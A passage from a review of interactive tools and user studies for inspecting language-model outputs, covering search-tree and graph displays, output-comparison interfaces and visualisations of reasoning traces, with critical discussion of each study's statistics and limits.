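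In a second test, Spinner and colleagues examined whether GPT-2 could adapt to a subject area. They trained it repeatedly from the same starting point, using 20 to 2,000 film reviews, and measured perplexity, which indicates how hard a text is for the model to predict. A perplexity of 40 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens. Perplexity was mostly 25 to 30 for the training reviews and 40 to 45 for unseen ones, and both tended to fall as the number of training reviews grew.

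The improvement became noticeable after a few hundred reviews, far more than a writer is likely to edit in an afternoon. Lower perplexity on film reviews also doesn't mean that a writer would prefer the adapted model. Participants in the non-expert study could not judge this because there was no time to show them the training function.

### GenNI: setting rules for many texts

*GenNI* (Strobelt, Kinley and colleagues, 2021), by contrast, lets a user steer the model by setting a rule for the search that every later text has to follow. It works with models that turn tables of data into sentences, for example by turning a restaurant's name, location and cuisine into a short description.

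The underlying model chooses a label for each word before it chooses the word. It learns these labels during training, and GenNI displays them as colours or letters. In one example, F stands for part of a restaurant's name and E for its cuisine. A user who wants descriptions with only the name, cuisine and type of place can write "the phoenix is a french pub." GenNI works out the labels, FFJKECT, and the user can make that sequence a rule. During beam search, GenNI removes any branch that breaks the rule, however probable its words are.

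The user then tests the rule on other restaurants, which GenNI calls a forecast. For Strada, a pub whose data includes no cuisine, the model wrote the name twice and invented a cuisine. It had to, because the rule demanded two words for the name and one for the food. The user corrects the sentence to "strada is a pub." and merges the two examples into a new rule:

$$\texttt{F(FJKE|JK)CT}$$

The vertical bar means "or". This rule allows a two-word name with a cuisine or a one-word name without one. It still has no room for "strada is an italian pub", so a forecast that happened to include no such restaurant would give a false sense of safety. GenNI also lets the user edit the rule directly, to allow names of any length and make the cuisine optional:

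$$\texttt{F+JKE?CT}$$

Here the plus sign means "one or more" and the question mark means "optional".

Even this version controls only the type of word at each position. It can require a cuisine in the right place, but it can't stop the model from writing "french" for a Japanese restaurant. A screenshot of the interface shows a similar problem. After the name was changed from Strada to Homer, the output had the required form but contained a placeholder for an unknown word instead of the name.

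Strobelt and colleagues applied GenNI to dates in eight formats and to restaurant descriptions that had to mention the location and whether the place was family-friendly. A model builder carried out both tasks, and the rules worked on the examples shown. During early testing, the tool also helped this person find a bug in the model's code. The paper reports no user study and does not compare error rates with and without the rules.

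Wang and colleagues classify GenNI under the analysis of syntax because it colours words by category, but I think its rules matter more for oversight. In generAItor, the user has to read each text to correct it, whereas a GenNI rule also applies to texts that nobody reads. However, as Spinner and colleagues point out, GenNI's users have to know in advance what they want to control.

### Long texts and random sampling

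Search trees become unwieldy as texts get longer. With three options at each of ten steps, there are 59,049 possible texts. Beam search with a width of 3 keeps at most three tokens per step, but a 300-token answer can still produce a tree of nearly 900 tokens. generAItor lets the user start the display at a later token, collapse the tree or show only words from a list.

Another problem is that today's chat models usually draw each token at random instead of using beam search, which Spinner and colleagues call the most common way to produce text from a language model. In the example at the start of this section, random draws at temperature 1 would give B–E 36 per cent of the time, A–C 20 per cent and A–D 15 per cent. The remaining 29 per cent would be texts that aren't in the table.

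The gap grows with the length of the text. If every token in a 50-token text has a probability of 0.9, random sampling will produce that text only about once in 200 attempts. A tree can still show where several tokens had similar probabilities and what a chat model might have written instead. But it no longer records how the system chose its answer, which was Spinner and colleagues' main reason for trusting the tree as an explanation. Sampling the model many times and merging the outputs into one display would better show what it tends to write.

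### Access to token probabilities

To draw the tree, generAItor needs the probabilities of the most likely tokens at each step. Spinner and colleagues expected most of generAItor to work with GPT-4, because OpenAI's API provided these probabilities.

OpenAI's newer models give less access to token probabilities. According to a user in the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, OpenAI has not provided them since o1-preview for any of its reasoning models, which write a reasoning trace before they answer. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes an error message that confirms the restriction. A test in *GPT-5.1/5.2* found that GPT-5.1 still returned probabilities with reasoning turned off, except when the answer had to follow a fixed data format. GPT-4.1 returned them even in that format. According to a user in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, its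 smallest version, GPT-4.1 nano, accepted a request for 20 alternatives per token, which would be plenty for a tree.

In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin reported an error when requesting probabilities from Gemini 2.0 Flash. Someone replied that Google's OpenAI-compatible interface did not support them yet, but did not say whether Google's own interface did.

These are users' reports about particular models, and access can change with any release. Probabilities alone are also enough only for drawing the tree. To edit a branch and continue from it, the user needs a model that will continue a half-finished text, and the training function requires access to the model itself. GenNI needs a model trained with its labels from the start. For now, the full range of controls is easiest to get with an open model that users can run themselves.

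## Switching between single outputs and a summary of many

Someone who reads one answer from a chat model has seen one draw from a wide range of possible texts, and can't tell whether it is typical or rare. Suppose the manager with the fire-drill memo requests 20 messages, and 3 of them give the wrong day. If the manager reads $k$ of the 20, chosen at random, the chance of seeing none of the wrong ones is

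$$\binom{17}{k}\Big/\binom{20}{k}$$

The chance of missing all three wrong messages is 85 per cent after reading one message, 60 per cent after three and 40 per cent after five. The manager would have to read 12 messages to bring it below 5 per cent. A manager who reads only one message and happens to pick a wrong one may also give up on a prompt that usually works.

Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) cite earlier research in *Beyond One Output* in which people made both mistakes while working on prompts. They also interviewed 13 researchers who use language models for open-ended tasks, ten of them PhD students. The interviewees routinely sampled several outputs, often five to ten, and usually read them in a notebook or a text file. One had recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand hundreds of times in ChatGPT, looking for rare behaviour. Long lists overwhelmed the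 interviewees, but they didn't want a summary that hid the text. They also had no agreed measure of how much texts differ. One had seen stories with many different plots, all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido, and wasn't sure whether to call them similar.

### How GROVE merges outputs into a graph

Reif and colleagues then built GROVE, which merges many outputs into one graph. Unlike generAItor's tree of the branches that beam search kept, it shows texts the model actually produced. It builds the graph in four steps:

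1. It splits each output into pieces, which are words by default but can be phrases or whole sentences.
2. It links the pieces of each output into a chain.
3. It compares pieces from different outputs and merges those that are similar enough into one node.
4. It joins runs of nodes that have no branches, to save space.

The merging step gives each pair of words $a$ and $b$ a score:

$$s(a,b)=\cos(e_a,e_b)-\frac{|i_a-i_b|}{20}$$

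Here $e_a$ and $e_b$ are embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the words' meanings, and their cosine is close to 1 when the meanings are similar. The second term penalises the distance between the words' positions, $i_a$ and $i_b$, in their outputs. GROVE merges the words if the score is above 0.5, a threshold the user can change, and if the merge would not create a loop in the graph. For very common words such as "the", it compares the neighbouring words instead. The same word scores 0.8 when its positions in two outputs are four places apart, which is high enough to merge, but only 0.5 when they are ten places apart, which is too low.

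The merged graph runs from left to right, like the text. A larger node means that more outputs contain the word. Common words sit near the middle and rare ones near the edges. Each output is a continuous line through its own words, so a passage that many outputs share appears as many lines running together. Merging also creates routes that no output took, such as the start of one message followed by the end of another, and the lines let the user tell these from real outputs. When the user compares several prompts, colours show which one each output came from.

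A list of the original outputs appears beside the graph. Selecting an output in the list highlights its line, and clicking a word in the graph makes every output without that word fade in both views. A slider fades rare words so that the main pattern stands out.

In one example, Reif and colleagues asked a model for short biographies of an invented historical figure. The graph shows that most of the characters are called Elara and that most of the biographies follow the same sentence pattern, which a reader could not tell from a single biography.

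The graph works best for short texts with a similar structure, such as several translations of the same line. It becomes tangled when the texts are long or very different. Reif and colleagues call the graph for the prompt "tell me a story about Seattle" at temperature 1 unreadable, except for showing that the stories differ. For random numbers between 1 and 100, they suggest a simple count or histogram is often clearer.

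### Graph or list?

Reif and colleagues compared the graph with a plain scrolling list in three online experiments. Participants played the role of game designers working on prompts for fantasy monsters and places. Each person used both displays, with different outputs in each, and the researchers balanced the order.

| Task | Participants (in the paired analysis) | Difference in accuracy, with 95% interval | Overall preference |
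|---|---|---|---|
| Judge which of two sets of outputs is more diverse | 47 (36) | Graph better by 12 points (3 to 21) | Strongly for the graph |
| Answer questions about 20 outputs from one prompt | 44 (26) | List better by 5.7 points (1.5 to 9.8) | Split, with strong views on both sides |
| Compare 20 outputs from each of two prompts | 40 (40) | List better by 10 points (4 to 16) | Spread across the scale |

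In the diversity task, the two sets came from the same prompt at temperatures 0.1 apart, and participants made as many comparisons as they could in three minutes per display. Each comparison took about 11 seconds less with the graph, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers counted the higher-temperature set as the more diverse one. In a small sample, the lower-temperature set can be more varied by chance, so some answers marked wrong may have accurately described the outputs shown.

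The questions about a single prompt were more specific, such as which name appeared most often, roughly what share of outputs mentioned something, and which of several texts the prompt could not have produced. In the two-prompt task, participants did not see the prompts and had to answer questions such as which set mentioned a name more often or which prompt a sentence had probably come from. The list's advantage there came from questions about details such as names, phrases and percentages. Participants spent about a minute longer with the graph in both tasks, but those differences could be due to chance.

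The single-prompt result is the least reliable of the three. The paired analysis left out the 18 of 44 participants who had not completed both displays, so it describes only people who were quick enough to finish.

Participants' opinions of the displays were a poor guide to their performance. In all three experiments, they favoured the graph when asked which display better helped them understand the range of outputs, even in the two experiments where they scored higher with the list. When they rated each display separately on understanding, effort and ease of use, the ratings did not differ significantly between displays.

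The results are reasonable grounds for offering both views. A manager could use the graph to see whether the messages vary, then use the list to count how many give the wrong day. Eighty per cent of participants were positive about the idea of a combined display, but the experiments did not test one. It would help only if people turned to the right view for each question, and in the single-prompt task their preferences were only weakly and non-significantly related to their accuracy.

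The experiments also provide little evidence about finding errors. In the closest question, participants had to identify a text the prompt could not have produced, but they knew what to look for and the right answer was on screen with the wrong ones.

### LLM Comparator: from a win rate to the responses behind it

Earlier tools combined a table of outputs with charts. *LLM Comparator* (Kahng, Tenney and colleagues, 2024) describes one that Google developers use to check whether a new model is better than an old one. Both models answer the same prompts, typically hundreds or thousands, and another language model produces a rating and a rationale for each pair of responses. Since the ratings vary from run to run and depend on which response comes first, the system collects several per pair, half of them with the order swapped, and averages them.

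The table has a row for each prompt, with both responses, the average score and a summary of the judge's reasons. Charts beside it show how often each model wins on each type of prompt, which reasons the judge gives most often, and which phrases are more common in one model's responses. Clicking "coding" in a chart filters the table to coding prompts, and clicking a score opens the individual ratings. Unlike GROVE, this interface has only one response per model for each prompt, so the charts can show that a model tends to lose on poetry, but not whether its response to a particular prompt is typical.

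Kahng and colleagues watched six Google employees use the tool for about 45 minutes each, on evaluations they had run themselves. Two started by reading responses. One of them hid the scores and tried to predict them, which is a good way to check whether the judge is reliable. Three looked for phrases they already knew to be bad signs, such as "I'm sorry", which often means that the model has refused a request. Another started from a chart, where one type of prompt had an unusually high win rate, which on its own would have suggested that the model was doing well. After filtering for that type, this person saw that the judge's reasons mentioned conciseness, checked the word counts, and found several irrelevant responses of one or two words.

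A survey of 26 users found that 18 often or always spent time reading individual responses. Of the 24 who answered a question about telling two models apart with confidence, 20 found the tool helpful for this. Only 12 of the 26 were satisfied with its features for finding patterns. Neither study had a comparison group, and the survey went only to people who had chosen to use the tool several times. Users may also be confident about a difference between models that isn't real.

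### ChainForge: many prompts and several models

ChainForge (Arawjo, Swoopes and colleagues, 2023) lets people test prompts on several models with little or no programming. The number of outputs grows quickly. Three instructions combined with four pieces of text make 12 prompts, and sending each to four models three times produces 144 responses. Users can read the responses in a grouped list or table, or plot a measure such as length or the share that passes a test.

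In a laboratory study, 21 people spent 75 minutes with ChainForge. They first chose a model and a prompt for making emails sound more professional, then tested an idea of their own with a researcher's help. They rated the interface 4.19 out of 5 on average, and 18 wanted to use it again. All 21 started with the same emails from the same three models, but eight chose PaLM 2, seven GPT-4 and six Claude 2. They noticed similar features but valued them differently, with one person liking PaLM 2's long emails and another rejecting them as too long. The task had no right answer, so the study could not measure whether the interface improved anyone's choice.

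The study by Arawjo and colleagues shows people changing their minds after seeing a second view. One participant had chosen a prompt for the quality of its text, then saw in a chart that another prompt produced outputs of more consistent length, and wanted to combine the two. Arawjo and colleagues concluded that people who see only one view may be biased towards whatever is easiest to spot in it. That is plausible, though a chart of lengths may also make length seem more important than it is.

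In the clearest case of someone finding errors, a graduate student from Indonesia asked several models what share of Indonesian students go on to university. The models gave different figures, and one gave a different figure in Indonesian than in English. The disagreement between the models made her curious, but she found that the answers were inaccurate only by comparing them with official statistics. She used no chart or average. If all the models had given the same false figure, a side-by-side display would have looked reassuring.

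Arawjo and colleagues also interviewed eight people who had used ChainForge or its code for real work. Six had used the interface and found it useful for trying out prompts, although people who had given up on it were unlikely to volunteer. People may also look at very few outputs even when a tool can handle many. One laboratory participant, an expert programmer, built an elaborate test with a chart at the end but ran only one prompt through it.

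### Losing one's place

None of these studies measured how much switching between views hinders users. In Reif and colleagues' experiments, each participant worked with one display at a time, so nobody had to find a sentence again after leaving the graph. Participants' comments suggest that remembering earlier text is a problem even within a single view. One complained of having to "scroll a lot and remember what you read 20 lines ago" in the list.

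Switching between programs is probably worse than switching between views in one program. Before LLM Comparator, developers at Google read responses in spreadsheets and calculated averages in separate notebooks, so they had to switch programs to find the examples behind a number. ChainForge keeps everything in one program but originally opened responses in a pop-up window. Some interviewees preferred to read responses next to the prompt while trying out ideas, and ChainForge's developers later added a slide-out panel.

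Links between the views should help, as they did in North and Shneiderman's experiment with census data. GROVE's highlighted lines let a user follow one output from the list into the graph. But GROVE recalculates the layout when the user filters by a word, so the other words may move. Keeping the user's place is also a problem in agent interfaces that put different levels of detail in separate tabs.

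Another approach highlights parts of the full text, so the reader never has to leave it. Gero, Swoopes and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale*, adapted ChainForge to highlight passages that several responses share word for word, or the five most distinctive words in each response. Reif and colleagues tried a similar display while designing GROVE, but decided against it because users still had to read every output.

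### Trusting a summary that a program computed

A program decides which items belong together before anyone sees a summary. GROVE's rule could make a serious mistake with the fire-drill messages. "Tuesday" and "Thursday" appear in the same position in outputs A and C, and both are weekdays. If their embeddings had a cosine of 0.7 (an invented figure), the score would be above the threshold and GROVE would merge them. The graph would then lose the fork that shows the error, although the list would still contain both words.

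Word order causes a different problem when output A gives the day before the time and output B gives the time before the day. Merging both "Tuesday" and "10:00" would create a loop, so GROVE can merge only one of them. The other would appear in two nodes, and a manager who looked at only one would undercount it. The slider that fades rare words is also risky, because it fades errors that appear in only a few messages, such as 3 out of 20.

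LLM Comparator's chart of the judge's reasons depends on even more computation. For each pair of responses, a language model summarises only the reasons on the winning side. If four of six ratings favour model A, the summary omits the reasons given for the other two. A language model then proposes ten labels, such as "is more concise", and the tool assigns reasons to labels by comparing embeddings. In the first, shorter paper on the tool, Kahng, Wexler and colleagues (2024) warned that embeddings also reflect sentence structure. "Provides more creative text" and "provides more detailed text" could therefore be grouped together. The later version has a model reword each reason three times and averages the embeddings to reduce the effect of phrasing.

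Kahng and colleagues tested this later version on ten pairs of models, which is more testing than most such tools get. Their reference was a separate model that agreed with human judgements 91 per cent of the time on a small sample. The tool's assignments scored 0.63 for overlap with the reference, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.43 and 0.19 for two standard clustering methods. But the ten labels covered only 43 per cent of the reasons, so a developer who reads the chart as a full account of why a model won could miss more than half of them. Users can add or remove labels and click through to the responses, which helps if they suspect that something is missing.

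Even a perfect grouping covers only the outputs in the sample. If a model gives the wrong day in 1 message out of 100, a set of 20 has an 82 per cent chance of containing no wrong message, in which case neither the graph nor the list can show the error.

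## Interactive displays of a model's reasoning steps

Comparing many outputs can show that a model's answers disagree, but not which step in a particular answer went wrong. Many models now write a reasoning trace, a step-by-step text before or alongside the answer. The trace may not reflect how the model reached its answer, but a reader can still check whether the steps support that answer. Chat windows usually show the trace as a long block of text. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested whether people find errors more easily when an interface presents the same steps in a different form.

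### Four ways to show the same solution

The experiment used short solutions to grade-school maths problems in four formats:

- Plain text gives the problem, the steps as ordinary sentences, and the answer.
- Stepped text divides the sentences into blocks and shows one block at a time.
- Pseudo-code turns each step into a line that resembles a computer program, next to a panel with the current value of each variable.
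- The node-link graph draws each quantity as a node and connects the nodes with lines that represent calculations, running from left to right.

The last three formats share a layout. The left panel contains the problem and a summary of its key quantities, and the right panel contains the solution. Each quantity has its own colour in both panels, so a reader can trace a number back to the problem without clicking. Buttons move the solution forwards and backwards one step at a time. In the pseudo-code format, all the lines stay on screen and the reader steps through them with the buttons, as a programmer does when debugging.

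One problem in the paper asks for the area, in square feet, of a bathroom with 10 six-inch tiles along its width and 20 along its length. Suppose a model gives this solution (the error is invented):

1. The width is 10 × 6 = 60 inches.
2. The length is 20 × 6 = 120 inches.
3. The width in feet is 60 ÷ 12 = 5.
4. The length in feet is 120 ÷ 10 = 12.
5. The area is 5 × 12 = 60 square feet.

Step 4 should divide by 12, which would give a length of 10 feet and an area of 50 square feet. In plain text, step 4 looks like all the others, and a reader who checks only its arithmetic will find nothing wrong. To catch the error, the reader has to notice that step 3 divided by a different number, or remember that a foot has 12 inches.

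In the graph, the width and the length form two branches that meet at the area. Both branches start with a number of tiles, multiply it by 6 and convert the result to feet. The two conversions are in matching positions, one marked "÷ 12" and the other "÷ 10", so the mismatch is much easier to see. The graph also shows that the width doesn't depend on the faulty step, so only the length and the area need correcting.

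A different error might not show in the graph. If the model had misread the tiles as eight inches wide, both branches would multiply by 8 and give matching results. To catch this, the reader would have to compare the solution with the problem, and the summary and colours would probably help more with that than the graph.

### The experiment with 125 students

Zhou and colleagues recruited 129 undergraduates from two US universities and analysed the results of 125. They excluded four who averaged less than 20 or more than 400 seconds per question, judging that they had probably guessed or got distracted. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one format.

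Each participant judged ten solutions of four to seven steps. One was correct, and each of the other nine contained a different kind of error, such as a wrong calculation, a missing step or a faulty unit conversion. The errors came from an existing dataset that labelled the wrong steps. Participants said whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong. They had no time limit.

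| Format | Verification accuracy (correct or incorrect) | Error localisation (wrong step named) | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Stepped text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

All three interactive formats did significantly better than plain text on verification and localisation, though stepped text was only just below the 0.05 significance threshold (p = 0.047 and 0.045). The three interactive formats did not differ significantly from one another in verification accuracy, so the experiment doesn't establish that a graph is better than stepped text. No two formats differed significantly in time.

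In the questionnaire, the graph got the highest ratings for understanding the solution and finding errors, and pseudo-code was rated the most engaging. People who had used stepped text were the keenest to study maths with their format again. The paper describes these results as preferences between formats, but each participant had used only one. Like plain text, stepped text got lower ratings than the graph for understanding and finding errors, even though its users found more errors than the plain-text group.

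### Problems with the scores and the baseline

Verification accuracy is not very informative by itself because nine of the ten solutions were wrong. Someone who called every solution wrong without reading it would have scored 90 per cent, more than the average for any of the formats. The paper's abstract calls these figures error detection rates, but they also count judgements of the one correct solution.

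It is possible to work out limits for the real detection rates. If $d$ is the share of wrong solutions that people caught and $c$ the share of correct solutions that they accepted, then

$$\text{verification accuracy} = 0.9\,d + 0.1\,c$$

With plain text, $d$ was at most 81.7 per cent, the value if everyone had rejected the correct solution. With the graph, $d$ was at least 84.0 per cent, the value if everyone had accepted it. The graph group therefore caught a larger share of the errors, regardless of how either group judged the correct solution. The difference could be as small as two percentage points or much larger.

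The effect on false alarms is harder to establish because each person saw only one correct solution, which gives about 31 answers per format. If 20 per cent of those were false alarms, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points in either direction, so even a large difference between formats could be due to chance.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance between correct and wrong solutions. They say a balanced test would have needed nine of each, and 18 questions would have tired people out. But five of each would have kept the test at ten questions, with each person seeing five of the nine kinds of error.

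This objection largely doesn't apply to error localisation. A person who called everything wrong and picked a step at random would name the right one only 14 to 25 per cent of the time, since the solutions had four to seven steps. The graph's lead over plain text is also larger on this measure, at 19 percentage points. It is unclear from the paper whether the reported localisation percentages cover all nine wrong solutions or only those that a participant had marked as wrong, but the graph group did better either way.

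Still, participants who noticed that nearly every solution was wrong had a good reason to keep looking for the error, which someone checking a mostly reliable model doesn't have. The students could also have solved the problems themselves, since they were meant for children in grades 3 to 8. Someone overseeing a system in an unfamiliar subject can't work out the answer first and then look for the step that departs from it.

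The baseline causes a different problem, because plain text lacked the two panels, the summary and the colours as well as the buttons. The experiment therefore can't attribute the better results to interactivity. If the summary and colours produced most of the improvement, a static page with both would be nearly as good. Hiding the other steps may not be essential, since the pseudo-code group saw all the lines together and did about as well as the group with stepped text. Only 57 per cent of that group were neutral or positive about the step-by-step presentation.

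The paper also reports the same Kruskal–Wallis test result, H(3) = 13.12 with p = 0.004, for verification accuracy, localisation and time. This test ranks all the scores and checks whether some groups tend to rank higher than others. Three different outcomes would almost never produce the same value, so at least two of the three are probably copying errors. The result for time looks wrong in any case, because the group averages are within seven seconds of each other while the times within each group have a standard deviation of about 40 seconds. The comparisons between plain text and each interactive format have their own figures, so the main findings on accuracy don't depend on the repeated number, but the statistics are harder to trust until somebody recalculates them from the data.

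Zhou and colleagues also overstate a smaller claim, that the benefits apply across all nine kinds of error. They base it on finding no significant difference between the formats for any single kind. But each participant saw each kind only once, so these comparisons could have missed quite large differences between one kind of error and another.

### The same argument as text and as a graph

In *Graphionale*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison between graphs and text. They had a language model lay out its reasoning as an argument map, then produced a graph and a text from it, so both contained the same statements. The text had headings and bullet points, like a typical chatbot answer.

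In the graph, nodes are premises, intermediate conclusions and the final conclusion, and the lines between them show support or objection. Ten people who tried an early version complained that the nodes felt like reading the text again. The final version therefore shortens each statement to a few words, such as "5am-6am", "walking toward" and "Statue of Liberty", and shows the full sentence on hover. Readers can also open and close branches.

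The researchers randomly assigned 204 people to the graph or the text, and to either verbal logic problems or visual shape-pattern puzzles. For each of 15 questions, participants gave an answer, saw the model's reasoning, and could then change their answer. The reasoning led to a wrong answer in five of the 15 cases, so participants would have done badly by always rejecting it.

On the verbal problems, people with the graph followed wrong reasoning 14.4 percentage points less often and replaced it with the right answer 12.7 points more often. On the hard verbal questions, the differences were 19.9 and 18.2 points. The graph showed no benefit on the easy ones, though each person saw only one easy question with wrong reasoning. With correct and incorrect reasoning counted together, the graph's advantage on hard verbal questions was 5.7 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.064).

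On the visual puzzles, the graph made people's decisions worse. They rejected correct reasoning 18.6 points more often and corrected wrong reasoning 23.3 points less often. Wang and colleagues suggest that a graph of statements poorly suits problems about shapes, because readers have to keep the picture in mind while they work through the graph. Consistent with this explanation, participants asked for highlights on the images themselves.

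For both kinds of problem, people were more satisfied with the display that worked less well. On the verbal problems, the graph helped them resist errors, but they found it less satisfying, harder to use and more demanding than the text. On the visual puzzles, they found the graph more satisfying, engaging and helpful, although it was also more work.

Zhou and colleagues' finding that a graph helps people catch errors therefore has some support for verbal reasoning, this time with the content held constant. The graph also had colours and expandable branches, so its shape may not fully explain the benefit. The benefit may also depend on the reader. In an exploratory analysis, it appeared mainly among people who said they enjoy effortful thinking. These people also tended to reject more correct reasoning when they had the graph.

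### Longer reasoning traces

A graph of seven steps fits easily on a screen, but real reasoning traces can be far longer. In *ReTrace*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) cite a small DeepSeek model that averaged more than 15,000 tokens on maths questions. They designed three displays for such traces and tried them with four experts. One was a node-link graph, which they dropped because its crossing lines made it no better than reading the steps in order when the trace was dense.

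The other two displays divide the trace into phases, such as the first attempt and the checking that follows it. One shows the phases as four large blocks, and the other as a timeline on which longer phases take up more space. Clicking a phase opens summaries of its parts, and clicking again shows the original text. A second language model divides the trace and writes the summaries.

Eighteen people used the timeline, the blocks and the raw text, with a different problem for each. They found the tasks easier with the timeline than with the raw text and reported a lower workload with the blocks. When they estimated what share of the trace the model had spent on checking, the median error was 14.6 percentage points with the raw text and 0.3 with either display. But the displays showed this share directly, so the question mostly tested whether people could read it off.

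The displays did not help people judge whether the model's final answer was correct. Seventeen of the 18 participants judged this correctly with the raw text, 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline. The problems were easy to check, which left almost no room for improvement. Completion times did not differ significantly either. All but one participant nevertheless preferred one of the displays to the raw text.

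In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) kept the graph and added automatic error flags. Their tool, ReasonDiag, links three views of a trace. An overview places all the steps on a line and connects each suspect step to later ones that depend on it with red arcs. Below it, a graph groups the steps into sections with short summaries. Selecting a step in either view scrolls the original text to that step.

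A mathematics student used the tool on a 97-step trace of an arithmetic problem. A red outline around the final answer showed that it depended on a suspect step. She clicked on it, followed the red path backwards and found that the model had borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it. In plain text, she would have had to search dozens of similar calculations for the error.

The flags are often wrong, however. On 13 traces that people had labelled sentence by sentence, the tool found 80 per cent of the errors, but only 31 per cent of the sentences it flagged were errors. At those rates, a trace with ten wrong steps would get about eight correct flags and 18 false ones. The false flags are partly deliberate, because the tool flags a factual claim when its web search finds conflicting evidence or none at all, and a logical step when it relies on even a small unstated assumption. Chen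 and colleagues argue that a false flag takes the user only a quick check, while a missed error leaves the user to search the entire trace. That is reasonable as long as users check the flags and remember that unflagged steps may also contain errors.

Sixteen people tried ReasonDiag and rated it an average of 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps. They did not compare it with another interface, and the study reports their ratings and comments but not how many errors they located. Some participants had the same trouble with dense graphs that had led Felder and colleagues to drop theirs. One said that with many crossing lines, "it becomes impossible to tell which node connects to which".

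### Editing the reasoning

*Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents HIPPO, which turns a model's reasoning into a tree of topics that grows node by node. Before the model answers, the user can edit, delete, add or regenerate nodes. HIPPO also pauses to ask questions when the reasoning depends on something about the user, such as their budget for a trip. When the user has finished, HIPPO replaces the original reasoning with the edited version, and the model writes a new answer based on it.

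In a within-subject study, 16 people used HIPPO and a plain-text version of the reasoning on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating their food. People could edit both versions, so being editable did not give HIPPO's tree an advantage over the text. On seven-point scales, HIPPO raised ratings for control from 4.19 to 5.75, for making sense of the reasoning from 5.19 to 6.44, and for awareness of its assumptions from 4.69 to 6.25. Confidence in the decision also rose, but the p-value of 0.049 is weak evidence because the study compared nine ratings. Satisfaction with the answer, useful insights, caution and interest in future use did not differ significantly.

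The greater sense of control may have come largely from HIPPO's questions rather than its tree. Participants rarely edited the tree except in response to a question, and the text version had no questions. Only four people added their own experiences or opinions to the text, and one said they knew they could edit it but didn't know where to start.

The paper's abstract says HIPPO lets users quickly identify and interrupt erroneous output, but the study reports no measure of errors found, and the dilemmas had no right answer to check against. After using HIPPO, seven participants felt more cautious about the final answer and seven felt less cautious. One of the latter trusted the answer more because it would reflect their own feedback. That is understandable for a question about a friend, but if the user's correction is wrong, an answer that follows it may seem more trustworthy than it is.

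*Vis-CoT* (Pather, Krasniqi and colleagues, 2025) reports whether editing led to correct answers. Users of the tool can flag a step, prune it along with everything that follows from it, or add a step for the model to continue from. In one example, a model counts the legs on a farm with 9 cows and 31 chickens. It gets 98, then adds two for the farmer. The user prunes that step, which also removes the final total of 100, and the solution ends at 98.

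Pruning works well there because the error comes near the end. For an ordinary solution, the tool connects each step only to the next one, so the graph is a list. If the error had been in the number of cows, pruning that step would also have removed the number of chickens, which doesn't depend on the number of cows. A graph with separate branches, like the one for the bathroom, would avoid this.

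The Vis-CoT paper reports that accuracy on planning problems was 92 per cent with the tool and 68 per cent with a version in which users could only accept the answer or start again. The study divided 24 participants between the tool and the comparison groups, but the paper doesn't give group sizes, statistical tests or the number of problems each person worked on. The difference is therefore very weak evidence that editing a model's reasoning leads to better answers.

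## Reasoning and evidence shown on request

Many chat products hide a model's reasoning behind a button, so only people who want to read it have to. This keeps the screen short, but it helps oversight only if the people who open the reasoning get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Evidence from studies so far that they do is limited and partly conflicting.

### Showing the rationale at once, later or behind a button

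*Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the timing matters. In the study, 68 people each entered six factual questions, such as whether Miami is a city on the American West Coast. Each answer came with a rationale, a step-by-step justification. Participants then accepted or rejected the answer and rated their trust and confidence.

The rationale appeared with the answer, after a short delay, or only when the participant pressed a button. Each participant saw only one version, so each group had 22 or 23 people. Everyone saw both sound and flawed rationales. Some rationales ended with a sentence expressing certainty, some with one expressing doubt, and some with neither.

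| Rationale | Answers accepted | Trust in the answer (1–5) | Confidence in the decision (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown at once | 89% | 3.92 | 5.66 |
| Shown after a delay | 95% | 3.91 | 5.60 |
| Behind a button | 88% | 4.03 | 5.59 |
| Sounded certain | 96% | 4.14 | 5.96 |
| No certainty wording | 91% | 3.97 | 5.59 |
| Sounded uncertain | 84% | 3.75 | 5.31 |
| Sound | 94% | 4.09 | 5.77 |
| Flawed | 86% | 3.81 | 5.47 |

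The timing of the rationale made no significant difference to acceptance, confidence, trust in the answer or trust in the system, but the groups were too small to rule out an effect. Based on the reported spread, the difference in acceptance between the immediate and button versions has a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points. Sun and colleagues also list no measure of who pressed the button, so some people in the button group may never have read a rationale.

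The certainty wording did change people's decisions. One sentence at the end raised acceptance from 84 to 96 per cent, although it contained nothing the reader could check.

Participants also accepted fewer answers when the rationale was flawed. But in the example printed in the paper, the flawed rationale puts Miami in California and still reaches the right answer. If the other questions followed this pattern, participants who rejected those answers rejected correct ones. The study therefore shows that people react to bad reasoning, but not that they would catch a wrong answer. Sun and colleagues also write that flawed rationales reduced trust more than showing no rationale did, but their experiment had no group that saw no rationale.

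Many participants commented that they used the rationale to check the model's logic. Some wanted a summary first, with the full version available if needed. These comments are a reasonable argument for offering the button as a convenience, even though it had no measurable effect on participants' decisions.

### How acceptance can rise without better judgement

Suppose someone judges 20 answers, of which 10 are right and 10 are wrong, first without explanations and then, for a similar set, with them (the numbers are invented):

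| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| All answers accepted | 11 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Correct judgements | 11 of 20 | 11 of 20 |

The explanations have made this person more willing to accept everything. Discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, is the difference between the two acceptance rates:

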